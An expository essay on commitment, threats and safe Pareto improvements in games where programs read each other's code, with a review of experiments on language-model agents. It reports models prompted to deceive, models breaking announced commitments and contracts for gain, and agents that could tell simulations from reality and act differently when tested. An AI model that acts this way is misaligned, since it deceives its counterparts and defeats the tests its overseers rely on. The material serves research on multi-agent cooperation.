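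Another gap in the argument, which Oesterheld has pointed out, is that a surrogate goal can improve on Bob's default without being his best option. Bob might do better by visibly committing, before Alice reads his code, to refuse. Anyone arguing for the surrogate goal has to explain why Bob would compare it only with his default and not with his other options.

### Playing a better copy of the same game

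Another approach changes the payoffs while keeping the players' incentives the same. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) ask which of several games a friend of both players should let them play. They suggest two assumptions. The first is that players never choose a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, so removing it changes nothing. The second is that players play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

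They illustrate this with three versions of Chicken. The second is the first with a dominated action removed, and the third is the second with every payoff *x* replaced by 2*x* + 4. Whatever would have happened in the first version, the matching outcome in the third is better for both players, so the friend should choose the third even with no idea who will swerve.

Players can also build such a game themselves using token games, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld introduced in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) and use for this purpose in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). The players first sign a binding agreement about what they will do in the real game after each possible pair of words, or tokens. Each player then secretly writes down a word, and both reveal their words. The words mean nothing by themselves.

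Their example is a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede.

| Original game | Second player dares | Second player swerves | Second player concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First player swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player never concedes, because swerving is always better for them. But conceding produces a combined payoff of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. If the players can pay each other, they can use this extra value to create a better game.

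| Token game | Second player writes "dare" | Second player writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **First player writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **First player writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", then under the agreement the first dares and the second concedes, which gives them 8 and 0. The first then pays the second 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. The other two outcomes in which at least one player writes "swerve" work the same way, with payments of 5 and 4. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

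Each token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This halves every temptation and every risk, so a player who would have dared has the same reasons to write "dare". The agreement can't simply abolish the crash, because if writing "dare" carried no risk, both players would have more reason to write it, and they could no longer expect the new game to go the way the old one would have.

### Which games can be improved?

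Whether a token game can help depends on which outcomes remain after the players remove all dominated actions. Suppose the players can destroy some of their own payoff but can't pay each other. A two-player game then has an improvement of this kind if none of the remaining outcomes is efficient in the full game. It also has one if exactly one remaining pair of payoffs is efficient, that pair is the best remaining result for one of the players, and that player sometimes gets less.

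If the players can make payments, an improvement exists when none of the remaining outcomes has the highest combined payoff in the full game. If some do, an improvement requires that one player get the same payoff in all of those outcomes. That payoff must be the player's highest or lowest in the remaining game, and the player must get a different payoff in at least one other outcome.

To find out how often these conditions hold, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player and searched all 350,000 for improvements.

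| What the players can agree on | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| A single outcome that replaces the whole game | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game in which they can destroy payoff | 10.6% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% |

Payments make by far the largest difference, but in 33% of all games they allow only one player to gain. Both players can gain in about 13% of games, and in nearly two thirds of those they prefer different improvements. Payments also make the selection problem harder, because the players can argue over how to share the gains. The older method of giving representatives different preferences, without payments, works in only 6.4% of games, but in those games both players nearly always prefer the same version.

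These figures are weak evidence about threat games, because random payoffs almost never produce the ties that a ransom creates. In the commitment game, payment and no threat tie for the highest combined payoff, but each player's own payoff differs between the two. Neither player has a strictly dominated action to remove. The conditions therefore fail, both for payments and for destroying payoff. A $10 bank fee on the ransom would break the tie but allow only a tiny improvement. Even if payments under the agreement were free, the agreement could cut Bob's losses by at most 1%, so a carried-out threat would still cost him at least $9,900.

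Surrogate goals avoid this obstacle because Bob's program plays the game with values that differ from his own. In a token game, he still plays according to his real values, so if the agreement made refusal harmless to him, he would always refuse, and the new game would no longer be a copy of the old one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld have one more method, which does work for the commitment game. The players sell an outsider a claim that pays out if they clash, and they receive a fixed sum for it in advance. Alice and Bob agree that Alice won't press the button, whatever tokens they choose. If the tokens match a carried-out threat, Alice pays the holder of the claim $500 and Bob pays $10,000. Each loses exactly what they would have lost if Alice had carried out the threat, so their incentives stay the same.

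Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of a clash should pay up to $210 for the claim. If Alice and Bob sell it for $210 and split the money equally, each is $105 better off whatever happens, as long as the buyer can't influence their choices and the price doesn't change what they expect of each other. No money is destroyed, but Bob still loses his $10,000 if neither gives way.

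## What do experiments with real programs and AI agents show?

Some researchers have let AI-written programs read each other's code, but only in games without threats. Others have tested how AI systems respond to threats, but neither side could see the other's code. None of the experiments below combines threats with visible code, so each gives only part of the answer for Alice and Bob.

### Language models that read and write code

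Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write programs and predict what other programs will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. In one version of the test, the researchers scrambled every name in the code so that the models couldn't guess the answer from a descriptive name.

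| Correct predictions | Original code | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |

The models did worse on programs that randomise. In the running example, a policy of refusing benefits Bob only if Alice predicts it with more than 91% accuracy, and none of these models reached that level. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much better programmers. However, the task was easier in one respect than predicting Bob, because its programs didn't read their opponent's code.

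In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game, and each program received the other's code when it ran. The models then looked at the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

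The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. One of their programs tried each possible move, used a simple rule to simulate the opponent's reply, and chose the move with the best result. But the programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that, when the models were adapting to what they had seen in earlier rounds. About 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program. Bob can't adapt in this way if he faces a single threat.

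Glass ran a tournament between nine strategies written in plain English instead of code. The strategies took turns either sharing a sum of money or keeping it all, and the model Claude Opus 4.6 acted as interpreter, reading both strategies to work out each decision. The winner was "share if and only if the recipient would share with this strategy". When this strategy met a copy of itself, both sharing and both keeping were consistent results, and the model ruled that both share. An interpreter's tendencies could also settle the unresolved case between a responsive Alice and a responsive Bob, but a tendency to share doesn't show whether Bob should pay.

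In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find the best reply to an opponent's code. The model writes a program and revises it using text feedback, which includes its score and any error messages, while the opponent's program stays fixed. The players take turns doing this. The method solved several simple coordination games and a grid game in which players gather food together.

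Both players want to coordinate in those games, but in the commitment game the same procedure would favour whoever's program came first, because the other player's best reply is to give way.

### How much do programs need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs knew about each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate their opponent. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player lost 1.

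With full visibility, they found equilibria with complete cooperation, equilibria with complete defection, and one in which both players cooperate 61% of the time. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, they used replicator dynamics, a model in which programs that score above average become more common. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation.

They then gave each program only probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. They measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that these probabilities removed. Each program also had a level of caution, the probability it required that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

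Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of 80% and had information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 when programs required a probability of 50%, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures assume that certain proofs are too long for the programs to find, but the length of those proofs is an open question. If the programs can find them, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

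Duclaux and colleagues also consider players who can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if nobody randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those the base game already had without randomised actions. This leaves only the outcome without a threat in Alice and Bob's action game, but leaves both payment and no threat in the commitment game. Hiding such changes therefore protects Bob if Alice needs visible code to make her threat binding, but not if she already has a machine that does this.

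### From cooperation to threats

The sudden shift to cooperation doesn't carry over to threat games, because it depends on both players gaining from it. Suppose a population of threateners, who either always bind themselves or never do, plays the commitment game against a population of targets, who either pay or refuse. Payers do better than refusers as long as anyone makes threats, and binding is profitable if more than a third of targets pay. Under the standard replicator equations, about 99% of randomly chosen starting mixes end with every threatener bound and every target paying. A carried-out threat hurts the target so much more than the threatener that refusers usually die out before threateners stop binding themselves.

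Readable code can reverse this. Suppose some threateners read each target's program and threaten only those who would pay. Targets then do better by refusing if there are more than nine of these readers for every threatener who always binds itself. Readers also earn more than threateners who always bind themselves as long as some targets refuse, so the readers' share grows. But if some targets also read code, and pay only threateners who always bind themselves, their threats become profitable again. The result depends on which programs the population starts with.

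Even without threats, evolution doesn't always favour cooperation. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to their three kinds of model, the pure score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones were each stable.

### How language models respond to threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models as targets in 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also had a version in which the threatener threatened to burn its own money instead, and one in which it made a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The models answered each scenario 20 times.

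In early trials, some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few pointless threats in their training text, where somebody who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think it will work. The researchers rewrote the instructions to get more varied answers and to discourage giving in to pointless threats. The trials show that a target's policy can depend heavily on its instructions, so the final experiment doesn't measure how often models give in by default.

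The purpose was to test surrogate goals, which require a model to treat a threat to burn money exactly as it would treat the real threat. Simply telling the model to do this worked poorly. A three-step method did much better:

1. Ask the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, have the model rewrite it as the ordinary threat it replaces.
3. Give the rewritten scenario to the model in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, and use its answer.

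The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. Further training on examples produced the intended behaviour about as well as the three-step method, but with more side effects in other situations. The training experiments, run in 2024, used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. No real threatener took part, so the study doesn't show whether one would believe in the surrogate goal.

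In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides publicly declared an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. No model withdrew or made a concession, though some reduced the level of violence.

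This resembles the clash between two unresponsive programs, in which neither side yields even if it believes the other's threat. But the models couldn't bind themselves or read each other's code, and 21 games is a small sample. The results also depended heavily on whether there was a deadline. Claude won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to three quarters.

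Payne also cites survey experiments that suggest a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control over whether to carry it out. Alice's machine relies on the same effect.

### Do AI agents keep their word?

If Alice and Bob were language models, they could announce their policies. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they announce. Three leading models played six games over ten rounds, stating a private plan, then announcing an action to the group, and then acting. In the settings with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were ones the model had privately planned to break. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding, which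 produced lasting differences in their payoffs.

Two other studies found similar behavior. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gave models public promises to keep in six one-shot games, and the models readily broke them out of self-interest. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models negotiated contracts and then violated them when it was convenient. Telling the models not to violate the contracts helped, but they often achieved substantially less as a result.

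None of these games involves extortion, but the temptation to break a commitment is similar. Alice saves $500 by withdrawing her threat after a refusal, and Bob saves $9,000 by paying once she is bound. A model's statement that it will press the button or refuse to pay is therefore weak evidence that it will. Something outside the model has to enforce the commitment. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tries this with agreements that models negotiate before a game starts. In one version the system turns the agreement into a formal contract, and in another it keeps only the conversation, which can leave the terms unclear.

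### Can the players trust the code they see?

In the experiments with programs, the researchers share each player's actual code and then run that same code. Outside a laboratory, either player could show one program and run another.

This possibility weakens Bob's commitment more than Alice's. Alice should hold back only if she sees at least a two-in-three chance that his refusal is genuine, while Bob should pay if he sees even a one-in-ten chance that her threat is genuine. If each commitment has a 50% chance of being genuine, Alice should make the threat and Bob should pay.

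DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that AI systems might verify commitments with interpretability tools, methods for working out what happens inside a neural network. But an agent may not want to check. DiGiovanni describes one that blocks information about the other agent's commitments until it can make its own, at the risk that the other agent does the same.

Developers update AI systems all the time, so a program can also change after the other player has read it. A player who can still revise their program has a weaker commitment. If only Bob's program can change, Alice commits to her threat and expects him to switch to paying. If only Alice's can change, Bob refuses and expects her to withdraw the threat. If both can change until the end, the game becomes a bare threat again, which Bob can safely refuse.

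Real agents may also commit in stages. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can first rule out some options, such as accepting less than half, and choose a complete program later. It can also hand the remaining decisions to a successor. In either case, reading its current code doesn't fully reveal what it will do.

### Does the simulated agent notice?

Kovařík and colleagues' theory of costly simulation assumes that a simulated agent can't tell it is being simulated, or can't act on that knowledge. If Bob's program can tell, it can refuse in every simulation and pay in reality. Alice then has no reason to believe the refusals she sees, so Bob's commitment no longer deters her. If Alice's program can tell, it can press the button in every simulation and hold back in reality, which weakens her commitment in the same way.

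Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that tests deter a program from misbehaving only if it can't distinguish them from the real interaction. To simulate Bob convincingly, Alice would have to reproduce everything he would see when the real demand arrived, including any evidence that her machine was connected.

The ability to tell also removes a causal Bob's reason to refuse, which was the suspicion that he might be the simulated copy.

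### Reading a neural network

Most modern AI systems don't have source code that explains their decisions. Their behaviour comes from a neural network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers learned in training. Lin and colleagues explain that another agent can't simply read these numbers, because they have no obvious structure and very different sets can produce the same behaviour. Todorov and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming a known rule that turns both players' numbers into actions.

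Anyone can check whether two sets of weights are identical, so Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies, would still work. To learn more, it's usually easier to run the network than to analyze its weights. But each run shows only what the network does in one situation, so no number of runs can establish that Bob will refuse every possible threatener.

This weakens any commitment that depends on the network's judgement, which is probably a bigger problem for the target than for the threatener. Alice can leave the threat to a simple machine that checks whether $1,000 has arrived. Bob's program has to distinguish threats from fair offers, and a short, readable program may not be able to do that.

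### Randomness and private information

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can give in to a threat once and refuse it the next time. In the running example, Alice can still be fairly sure that Bob's refusal is firm if she simulates him 20 times and he refuses every time. Her threat is profitable only if he pays at least a third of the time, and if he did, the chance of 20 refusals in a row would be at most about 1 in 3,300.

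Bob has a harder time ruling out a threat. Suppose he simulates Alice's response to a refusal 20 times and she never presses the button. Even if she would press it 10% of the time, he has about a 12% chance of seeing this result. So when the agents' behavior is partly random, Alice can still believe a reliable refusal, but a threat she only sometimes carries out can be dangerous enough to make Bob pay.

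Running more simulations doesn't help if they leave out something the real agent knows. An AI agent's behavior depends on its instructions, its memory and the conversation so far, as well as its weights. Alice might have a perfect copy of Bob's model but not know that Bob's owner has told the model to pay in an emergency. Bob might have a perfect copy of Alice's model but not know that Alice's owner has forbidden it to press the button. This private information weakens both commitments unless the players can also prove what their agents have been told.
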